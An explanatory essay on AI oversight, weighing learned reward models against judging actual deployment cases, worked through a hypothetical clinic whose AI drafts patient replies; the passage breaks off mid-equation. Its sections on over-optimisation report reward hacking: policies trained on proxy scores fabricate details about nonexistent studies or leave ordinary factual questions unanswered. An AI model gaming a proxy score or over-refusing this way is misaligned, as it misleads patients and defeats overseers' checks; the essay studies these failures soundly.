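# Overseeing the cases at hand instead of learning general human values

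## Judging actual cases versus learning values in general

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people they serve want them to. Much of the research involves teaching a system a general function that scores any behaviour by how good it is according to human values. A more modest alternative is to focus on the inputs and outputs that actually come up in use, without learning a general function. Someone with the authority to judge them reviews them all, or enough of them to draw reliable conclusions about the rest.

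Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 replies a month to a clinic's patients. One patient, for example, forgot this morning's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two tonight. A clinician needs three minutes to judge whether a draft is fit to send, so judging all of them takes 500 hours, roughly the working month of three full-time clinicians. To reduce that time, the clinic could collect a few thousand judged replies, fit a function that scores any reply to any message, and use its scores from then on to decide which drafts to send. Or it could aim only for sound judgments on this month's 10,000 drafts, perhaps by having clinicians read a random sample or the drafts most likely to be bad.

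The clinic is hypothetical, but real ones come close. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including live pilots that produced 9,621 and 21,323 drafts. Clinicians used about 20% of the drafts in the smaller pilot and 12% in the larger. Three minutes per draft is a little slow. Kummervold and Johnsen (2011), in *Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet*, found that physicians took an average of 2.3 minutes to answer a patient. In the access logs that Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) analysed for *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, physicians offered AI drafts spent a median of about 30 seconds reading and about a minute replying, though checking a draft properly can mean opening the patient's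 chart. Even at a minute and a half per draft, the clinic would need 250 hours a month. In the same logs, reading time rose by about 22% once the drafts appeared, while reply time did not change significantly, so a clinic that has a person look at every draft may not save any time.

### The vocabulary, on the clinic's messages

The *overseer* is the person, group or AI-assisted process that decides whether an output is acceptable. In the clinic, this might be whoever is on duty or a panel of three. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had three experts answer the same 40 messages and then treated one expert's reply as a draft for another. That draft would have saved the second expert only 24% of the edits, about as much as the best AI drafts saved. The experts' replies barely overlapped on contingency planning (what to do if things get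 worse), and some clinicians said that such advice burdens patients more than it helps them. These figures probably exaggerate how much clinicians disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, since two clinicians can write quite different replies and each be happy to sign the other's. Still, an error rate means little until the clinic has decided whose judgment counts as correct.

*Deployment cases* are the inputs an AI receives in use, together with its outputs. Here, they are the month's 10,000 messages and the AI's drafts for them. A test question that an engineer made up is not a deployment case, even if it looks realistic.

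A *value function* scores every possible outcome or action by how good it is according to human values. It would score the reply about the missed tablet, replies to messages no patient has ever sent, and the clinic's decision to close on Fridays. Nobody has such a function. People do have *reward models*, which are functions trained on a set of human judgments to score outputs. The clinic, for example, might collect 3,000 judged replies and train a network to predict the clinician's verdict.

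In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed aligning AI with a reward model trained on the user's feedback. The reward model's scores then train the AI by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a higher score. They observed that a correct reward function exists almost trivially, because if any behaviour avoids the problems in question, a function that rewards all such behaviour and nothing else will do. They added that with unlimited data from the right distribution, even a lookup table would work. This doesn't tell the clinic whether 3,000 examples are enough to find the function.

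A lookup table of 10,000 verdicts, one for each draft, would settle all of this month's cases but be useless for next month's. A reward model can score any input, this month or next, but the score may be wrong. Some people also doubt that a single score is the right thing to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes how much alignment work assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and cites critics of that view going back to 2018.

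*Induction* means inferring a general rule from examples and then applying it to new cases. From 300 judged replies the clinic might infer that a reply which changes a dose without mentioning kidney function is unacceptable, and apply that to whatever comes in. *Transduction* means going from the examples straight to the answers for a given set of new cases. The clinic lays its 300 judged replies beside the other 9,700, notices that 600 of those are near copies of an appointment confirmation the clinician has already approved, and marks the 600 acceptable. It has learned no rule about appointment confirmations in general and didn't need one. (Vladimir Vapnik, who introduced the idea to machine learning in the 1990s, advised against solving a more general problem on the way to the answer one needs.)

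Drawing conclusions about unjudged cases from judged ones requires an assumption that links them, usually that they are *exchangeable*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, the joint distribution of $(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ must equal that of $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. If 300 judged replies and one new reply are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely to be the worst of the 301 than any other.

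*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, though. Suppose a software update last night made every draft somewhat better or somewhat worse, and nobody knows which. The drafts are no longer independent, because one bad draft suggests a bad update, which makes another bad draft more likely. They can still be exchangeable, because no ordering of them is more likely than another.

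Exchangeability fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the kinds of cases used for training or calibration and those met in use. The clinic collects its judgments in August, but in November patients write about flu and a drug recall, and no August message resembles theirs. Leike and colleagues regarded this as a serious problem for reward models and saw no principled solution. One of their stopgaps was to detect unfamiliar inputs and defer to a human operator, so even a research programme for learning a general function relies on judging the case at hand when the function meets inputs unlike those it was trained on.

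### Three choices that people run together

Choosing between learning human values and judging cases involves three separate decisions, not a single choice along one scale. The clinic can combine these decisions in almost any way.

A clinic whose AI drafts replies to patients' messages has to decide how much of human values the AI should learn. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what people want over the very long run, while narrow value learning aims to learn something like wanting an appointment on Tuesday, an example from Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Most of the clinic's messages involve fairly narrow values, but judging even a single case can require broader ones. Suppose a man with advanced cancer asks whether he could stop chemotherapy in time to enjoy his daughter's wedding. Whoever judges the draft reply needs a view on honesty and on how to weigh a good month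 against a longer life. By contrast, a function that checks whether any reply to any message gives doses in milligrams is completely general but contains almost nothing about human values.

The clinic also has to decide whether it wants a general function or just answers for the given cases. Researchers can measure these separately. *SERPO* (2026) describes a way to train a language model further on the questions it has to answer, without reference answers or outside feedback. After training, a hidden grader scores the model's new answers to those questions, and a separate set of questions measures how much of the improvement carries over. A method could do well on the given questions without improving the model's answers to others. That might be fine for a clinic clearing a month's backlog, but it would have to start again with the next month's cases.

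It also matters when someone judges the cases. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor of an assistant that explains test results now checks it. AI-generated personas hold thousands of simulated conversations with the assistant, an AI grader scores them, and people audit the grader from time to time. This process judges cases without a general theory of values, but none of the cases come from deployment. When 131 patients tried an earlier version on their own test results, the researchers made some initial accuracy checks but neither logged the answers nor reviewed them systematically.

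The timing of human judgments also doesn't determine whether they produce a general function or only verdicts on particular cases. Leike and colleagues wanted users to keep correcting the reward model while the AI trains, because the AI learns to exploit a frozen one. Their method produces a general function, even though the judging continues while the AI acts. A clinic about to send 40 fixed vaccination letters can have a clinician approve every one before the campaign starts, without anyone learning a general function.

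Since the choices are separate, the two approaches can use the same components. In best-of-N, a common technique, the AI writes several answers to one live question and a reward model or other learned checker ranks them. For the patient with the missed tablet, the AI might write eight replies and return the one that scores highest. The clinic would then be using a general scoring function to settle a single case.

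A score alone, however, comes with no error rate. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that guarantee one by ranking a new case among cases already judged. Many of these methods are built on a learned score. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) uses a checker's score to decide which of several sampled answers enter a final set. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes Conformal Alignment, a 2024 method by Gui and colleagues that trains a predictor of how well the overseer would rate an output, then selects the outputs whose true score should clear a threshold. The clinic would have to train the predictor on some of its judged replies and use the rest to set the cut-off. A poor predictor would leave it with fewer replies to release, but the guaranteed error rate would still hold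 as long as the cases were exchangeable.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) works out one such combination for reward models that score steps of reasoning. It uses judged examples to turn the raw score into a cautious estimate of the AI's chance of success, which determines how many answers to sample. The paper proves that the probability of success is at least $C(1-\beta)$, where $C$ is the target success rate and $\beta$ is the chance that the estimate is too optimistic. A 95% target and a 10% chance of over-optimism therefore guarantee at least an 85.5% chance of success. The reward model alone could not provide this guarantee, which depends on the judged cases and the exchangeability assumption.

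### What a fair comparison has to weigh

To help the clinic, a comparison of the approaches has to consider together what each one guarantees, the assumptions behind that guarantee, how many judgments it needs and its worst failure. Comparing them on a single point makes it easy to pick the one that favours a particular approach.

A guarantee about the average error rate still allows errors to cluster in one kind of case. Suppose the clinic has a method that keeps unacceptable replies to 2% on average. That allows 200 bad replies in a month of 10,000, and all 200 could fall among the 250 messages about blood thinners. The standard conformal guarantee is an average of this kind, and an exact guarantee for every kind of case is impossible without further assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs* points out. These guarantees also don't certify that a reply is medically right.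 *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which bounds how far an AI judge departs from human judges, cautions that its guarantees are statistical and hold only under the stated assumptions.

Leike and colleagues wrote that reward modelling assumes a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Conformal methods replace the first assumption with exchangeability, which is a real improvement when the clinic's messages are stable from month to month but not much of one in the week of a drug recall. Both approaches still rely on the second assumption. If the clinician can't tell a good reply from a bad one, the reward model learns from the clinician's wrong judgments and the case-by-case check applies them directly.

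A reward model saves human time because nobody has to give feedback on every interaction. If the clinic's messages double, reading them all takes 1,000 hours, while a reward model needs no new judgments so long as the new messages resemble the old. But training the reward model can require many judgments at the start. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned their drafting models on 144,000 patient–clinician exchanges, which the hospital already had on file. Judging that many drafts at three minutes each would take 7,200 hours.

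Sampling is far cheaper than either. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) measured how often an AI judge agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. Its method needed about 870 human labels to estimate the agreement rate with an interval ten percentage points wide, and about 1,970 for an interval of seven points. At the clinic's pace, those labels would take 43.5 and 98.5 hours, respectively. But sampling only estimates an average, so the clinic still wouldn't know which of the unread replies were bad.

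The worst failure is the hardest to compare, because the approaches fail in different ways. If a reward model scores reassuring replies slightly too high, an AI that trains on it can drift towards reassuring everyone, including the patient with chest pain, and the same fault then affects thousands of replies. A clinician's slip on one draft usually harms one patient, but that harm can be severe. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of draft replies to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4, now a very old model, wrote the drafts, so the rate is no guide to current systems, but an "unacceptable" reply can evidently be anything from clumsy to lethal.

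Mistakes by the overseer aren't rare either. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested physicians on AI drafts, some of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the summary in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* If 200 of the clinic's 10,000 drafts contained errors and its clinicians did no better, about 130 erroneous drafts would reach patients despite 500 hours of careful reading.

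## How a reward model is learned and where it goes wrong

Most reward models start from comparisons, since people usually find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to put a number on either. The clinic has its AI write two replies to the same message, and a clinician picks one. After a few thousand picks, the clinic fits a function $r$ that gives every reply a score, choosing it so that the scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

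$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

For the patient who forgot a blood-pressure tablet, reply $a$ says not to double tonight's dose and explains when to call the clinic, while reply $b$ only says not to double it. If $a$ scores 2.0 and $b$ scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that the clinician picks $a$. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

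To fit the function, engineers typically take a pretrained language model, give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its weights to make the clinician's picks as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for each comparison as $\log(1+e^{r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{chosen})})$. For the two replies above, the penalty is 0.20 if the clinician picked $a$ and 1.70 if the clinician picked $b$, so the weights change most when the model scores the rejected reply well above the chosen one.

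The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to a message changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can't establish what score makes a reply fit to send. One reply can win a comparison even when both are dangerous. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that two replies are equally good or that half the clinicians strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

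The clinic then trains the AI that drafts the replies, which researchers call the *policy*, to earn high scores. The training usually subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the original AI:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the AI before training, $\pi$ is the AI after it, and the KL divergence measures how much their distributions of replies differ. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the AI, but it still shifts the distribution of replies that patients receive, by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.2 for the best of eight replies.

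The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score far more replies than people can. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for 600 steps and scored 512 replies at each step, or 307,200 per run. At three minutes a reply, clinicians would need over 15,000 hours to do the same, which is about two and a half years at the clinic's 500 hours a month. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of scores, which a few hundred careful verdicts can't provide directly. A reward model also applies the same standard to every draft at any hour, which clinicians working in shifts can't guarantee.

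A single standard is a drawback when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user, and even the best, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area.

### Low error on test pairs, high regret in use

The usual way to check a reward model is to hold back some comparisons and count how many it ranks correctly. If the clinic's model ranks 800 of 1,000 held-back pairs correctly, it will very probably get between 77% and 83% right on further pairs from the same source. The test doesn't measure accuracy on pairs from another source, and it counts a trivial misranking the same as a lethal one.

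*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of this danger. An AI gives a good answer to a prompt (true acceptability 0.9) 49% of the time, a middling one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a poor one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which at the clinic might be a very warm tone. Suppose the poor answer scores 1 on this feature and the others score 0. The good answer then gets a reward of 0.54, the middling one 0.36, and the poor one 0.64, the highest of the three. Yet the reward model would correctly rank 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from this AI, because the poor answer is so rare.

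Training with the penalty above makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\lambda)$. With these numbers, a little optimisation helps and a lot is disastrous:

| Optimisation | Good answer | Middling answer | Poor answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Light ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Heavy ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

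*Regret* is the total value lost compared with a system that behaved well throughout. Under heavy optimisation, regret is about 0.5 per answer, the highest possible in this example.

Low error does limit regret under certain conditions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learned reward's average error on the AI's replies before training. Suppose that neither the trained AI nor the best possible AI makes any reply more than $C$ times as likely as it was before training. The learned reward's average error on either AI's replies is then at most $C\varepsilon$. If the trained AI also gets at least as much learned reward as the best one, its regret is at most $2C\varepsilon$. But $C$ can be huge. A reward that is exactly right about 98% of replies and off by 0.5 on the other 2% has an average error of only 0.01, but the error rises to 0.5 if the AI writes only replies from that 2%. The KL penalty limits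 such shifts on average, though not for every reply.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a similar formal result for Bradley–Terry models, which Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 for rewards that are linear in known features. The fitted reward converges to the true one as data accumulate, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough.

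In practice, the comparisons tend to miss the outputs that matter. A draft can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. The model is most likely to overrate drafts where it has seen few comparisons that could have corrected it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift that training itself causes, as the policy discovers styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data. So even if patients' messages never changed, the clinic's August comparisons would be poor evidence about the drafts an AI writes after training on them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds RLHF's error with a separate term for this shift, which can be reduced by comparing drafts closer to those the trained policy writes.

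Perfect ranking would not be enough either, because the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the scores' variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train the policy more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. This failure is fairly safe, since the clinic would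 see that its drafts weren't improving.

### How much over-optimisation costs

In 2022, OpenAI researchers measured how far a policy can safely pursue a learned score. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the true ("gold") score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

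$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and data. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and going twice as far wipes out the whole gain. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

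The clinic's 3,000 judgments would have been little data in 2022, but pretrained models have improved since. Wang and colleagues reached about 80% held-out accuracy with 3,000 comparisons and a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation has persisted, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it even in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

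Wang and colleagues measured the share of a policy's gain in proxy score that was not matched by a gain in gold score, $1 - \Delta z_{\text{gold}}/\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}$, with both scores in the same units. After 600 steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. On average, the policies ended with higher gold scores than they started with.

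The averages hide which faults each proxy rewarded. Two of the proxies had nearly identical accuracy, and neither distinguished true statements from false ones, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded the appearance of diligence. Policies trained on the first invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on the second invented far less, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A clinic using reward models that scored equally well on its held-back pairs could therefore get an AI that invents drug interactions or one that tells patients to read the leaflet.

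Medical tasks show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on scores based on written criteria and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined over the next 360 steps while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. In the simplest version of their model, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. If reading two replies takes six minutes, the clinic would need 30,000 hours of reading instead of 300. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons,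 $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the results closely, but $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Most of these experiments use a stronger AI in place of human judges. Researchers can then measure the gap between the proxy and this gold model, but the gold model may also misjudge some outputs, and a policy could exploit those mistakes without anyone noticing the loss in quality.

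### What a benchmark score buys

For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. A year later, it still scored highest on this benchmark among the conventional reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026).

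How useful that score is depends on how hard the clinic intends to optimise. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and performance at picking the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning with 17 of the models, those scoring from about 50% to 68% gave similarly good results. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored highly. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because choosing among 16 drafts keeps the AI close to what it already writes, while reinforcement learning can move it much further away. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

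*OSReward* (2026), one of the newer benchmarks that cover harder work, tests whether AI judges can tell if an agent operating a computer has completed its task. It gives about 90% accuracy as a common threshold for using a judge in training, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. The three-answer example above would have met that threshold at 92% and still led the policy to the worst answer, so it is hard to see how any accuracy threshold alone could make training safe.

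### What people can test, directly or by analogy

A better judge who can look at the outputs can at least discover over-optimisation. So how much people should trust a learned component depends on whether they can test the behaviour that matters, and there are three situations to distinguish.

People can sometimes test a reward model directly. If it predicts what a clinician would say about a draft, the clinic can settle any doubtful prediction by asking the clinician (assuming the clinician sees everything relevant). The clinic doesn't have to check every prediction, as long as it could check any of them. Suppose it has ten candidate predictors, one of which is good, but doesn't know which one. It can run all ten, ask the clinician when their predictions differ, and drop the predictors that keep getting it wrong. After some extra questions, it gets predictions about as good as the best candidate's.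 How the predictors work internally doesn't matter, provided that they affect things only through their predictions.

Sometimes the important behaviour is too expensive to test but resembles behaviour that people can test. The clinic might want to predict what a specialist would advise after a full week with a patient's records, when it can afford to pay only for ten-minute reviews. It can train and test a predictor on those reviews and hope that the skill carries over. This relies on transfer learning, the ability to apply what a system learned on one task to a different one. The skill may well transfer, but the clinic has no direct way to check.

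The most worrying situation is when the important behaviour doesn't resemble anything people can test, and this seems to be true of AI systems that infer human values and then act on them. Imagine an AI that observes patients, infers what they value, and reorganises the clinic's care to serve those values as well as possible. The clinic can test its predictions of what patients will do. But a patient who often skips the evening tablet may dislike the side effects, care less about a long life than the doctors do, or just be forgetful. All three explanations can predict the same skipped tablets, but they call for different care. The AI can therefore predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the values, and its plans for the clinic may be too unlike anything patients have done before for the predictions to be a useful check.

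The clinic's own reward model is much easier to check, because clinicians can read any draft it scores, but they have to keep reading as training continues. If the clinic freezes the model and trains against it for hundreds of steps without checking, it is assuming that the scores will stay accurate on new drafts, which clinicians could have tested.

Correcting a reward model during training can make a large difference. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 in the role of the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 and took on the order of 100,000 gradings. Using a weaker, fixed grader as the reward model recovered only 8% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall, and the grader's agreement with the expert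 generally declined as training went on. They then periodically collected new expert gradings, with written reasons, of the stories the model was currently writing, and retrained the grader on them. This recovered the full gain with a third of the expert gradings that direct training used, or about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth.

### Whether large models generalise human judgment well enough

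Someone could object that this underrates large models because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Perhaps they already have a concept of a good reply that also applies to unfamiliar cases, and a few thousand comparisons are enough to identify it.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style. Most of the earlier models listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) averaged between 65% and 72% on it, while a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million comparisons averaged 96.0%. On the hard subset, where several earlier models scored below 50%, the Skywork model scored 93.5%.

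Reward models perform worse when the material changes, but the size of the drop varies. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One model with 8 billion parameters ranked 79.3% of held-out pairs correctly on its own dataset but only 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Part of that gap arose because Anthropic's comparisons are harder, since even a model trained on them scored only 72.6%. Transfer therefore accounted for about 12 of the 18 points lost, and the average loss from transfer across all their tests was about 5 points. Some of that loss may not be a failure to generalise, because the preferences came from annotators with different instructions and, in one dataset, from GPT-4.

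The gap is wider for long research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, picked the better of two reports only 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. General-purpose language models that compared the reports directly mostly did better, with 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92% for GPT-4.1. This supports the idea that broad models adapt to new tasks better than specialised scorers. However, the "correct" answers came largely from AI graders using detailed criteria, with human experts removing clear disagreements, so the benchmark may overstate the accuracy of models that judge as those graders do. GPT-4.1 also fell to 60% when it had to pick the best of three reports.

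On this evidence, the optimists are right that large models can often extend human judgments to new material, and the newest models probably do it better than those tested here. That is a good reason for the clinic to use a reward model on drafts that its clinicians could check. It is a much weaker reason to trust an AI's inferred values, because every accuracy figure here compares a model's judgment with one that a person or another AI was able to make. Success on many kinds of checkable judgment might still be some evidence about uncheckable ones. But a model's accuracy can fall 12 points just from moving from one set of helpfulness ratings to another, and deciding what patients ultimately value differs from rating replies far more than those two sets differ from each other.

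## What can be gained by predicting only the given cases

Vapnik's principle that one shouldn't solve a more general problem on the way to a particular answer suits a clinic that needs only this month's 10,000 verdicts. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, Vapnik (2006) gives a mathematical reason why the narrower problem might be easier. A general rule has to work on an infinite space of possible inputs, while the clinic's cases form a finite list. Rules that differ only on inputs outside the list are equivalent for the clinic, so the learner only has to choose among the finitely many ways of labelling the list. Vapnik adds that the standard proofs about general rules already involve this finite problem. The hard part of these proofs is to bound how far a rule's error rates on two finite samples can differ, and the bound is then extended to the whole space.

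Formally, the learner receives $m$ labelled cases $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_m, y_m)$ and $u$ unlabelled ones, $x_{m+1}, \ldots, x_{m+u}$. It outputs a label $\hat{y}_i$ for each unlabelled case, and its error is

$$\frac{1}{u} \sum_{i=m+1}^{m+u} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i \neq y_i\},$$

the share of those labels that are wrong. Nothing else counts. At the clinic, $m$ might be 300 and $u$ 9,700. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, study two versions of this setting, both due to Vapnik. In one, the whole population is fixed and chance decides only which cases get labels. In the other, labelled and unlabelled cases are independent draws from one distribution. The clinic can bring about the first version itself, by choosing at random which of this month's drafts a clinician reads.

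### How the other drafts can change a label

Suppose the clinic scores each draft from 0 to 10 by how far it departs from the clinic's standard advice, and assumes that drafts are acceptable up to some cut-off. A clinician has approved a draft at 0 and rejected one at 10. With only these two verdicts, a natural choice is to put the cut-off at 5, as far as possible from both. A new draft at 6 would then count as unacceptable.

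The rest of the batch is five unjudged drafts, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs but only six ways to label these drafts, one for each gap between neighbouring points. Among the labellings that fit the judged drafts, Vapnik's large-margin method picks the one with the widest gap. That gap runs from 6 to 10, so the cut-off moves to 8 and the draft at 6 becomes acceptable, even though nobody has judged any more drafts.

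Using the layout of the test cases helps if acceptable and unacceptable drafts form separate clusters. Vapnik reports two tasks in which it greatly improved accuracy. The first was a 2001 competition to predict which molecules would be biologically active, with 1,909 labelled molecules and 634 to classify. A support vector machine (a method that separates classes by the widest gap) was right 74.5% of the time when it ignored the layout of the test molecules and 82.3% when it used it. On the second task, sorting texts, the error rate fell from 30% to 15%.

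The clinic should expect mixed results. Its near-identical appointment confirmations probably form a tight cluster. But a draft that wrongly says 50 mg instead of 5 mg may be so close to the correct version that there is no gap between them, and a method that looks for gaps will tend to approve both.

Seeing the test cases does not guarantee better predictions in general. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz proved that for every transductive method there are problems on which its average error is at least $(d-1)/16m$, provided there are at least as many unlabelled cases as the $m$ labelled ones. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way (it is 1 for cut-offs on a line). Ordinary rule-fitting, which ignores the unlabelled cases, comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The gain therefore has to come from information about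 the labels in how the cases are laid out.

Knowing the cases in advance can also help when the learner must answer them one at a time, in an order that an opponent might have chosen. This is normally much harder than learning from a random sample. *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning* (Kakade and Kalai, 2005) shows how to convert an efficient method for random samples into one for this harder setting, provided the learner sees all the unlabelled cases beforehand.

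### How few judgments it saves when the cases share a source

Theorists compare the two kinds of learning precisely using a game that Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes as filling in a blank. An adversary picks $n$ labelled cases, one label is hidden at random, and the learner has to predict it after seeing all the others.

The *one-inclusion graph* turns this game into a problem of drawing arrows on a graph. Suppose three drafts, A, B and C, are ordered from least to greatest departure from standard advice. With a cut-off rule, there are four possible sets of acceptable drafts: none, A alone, A and B, or all three. The graph has a point for each set, and a link joins two points if their sets differ on exactly one draft. The points therefore form a chain with three links. Each link represents a situation in which the learner can't tell which of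 two sets is the true one. For example, if the learner knows that A is acceptable and C isn't, but B's label is hidden, then B could be acceptable or not.

A learner has to choose one end of every link, which we can show as an arrow pointing to its choice. It makes a mistake if the truth is at the other end, so its worst-case error is the largest number of arrows leaving any one point, divided by $n$. Suppose the clinic calls a draft unacceptable whenever both answers are possible. All the arrows then point the same way along the chain, and at most one leaves each point. The error is therefore at most 1 in 3 with three drafts, and at most 1 in 301 with 301 drafts.

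A learner's error rate can depend on how it chooses among the rules that fit the visible labels. Dughmi gives the example of rules shaped like rectangles, where everything inside the rectangle gets one label and everything outside gets the other. A learner that picks an arbitrary rectangle consistent with the visible labels can be wrong every time. One that always picks the smallest such rectangle is wrong at most $4/n$ of the time in two dimensions, because only the few points that determine its sides can cause a mistake.

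The comparison is with *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), the standard model of learning a general rule from random examples. If some available rule fits the labels perfectly, the two models need essentially the same number of examples. When no rule fits perfectly, as is surely true of clinicians' verdicts, the question is harder. Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2024), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, proved that

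$$m_{\text{PAC}}(\varepsilon, \delta) \le m_{\text{trans}}(\varepsilon/4) + \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

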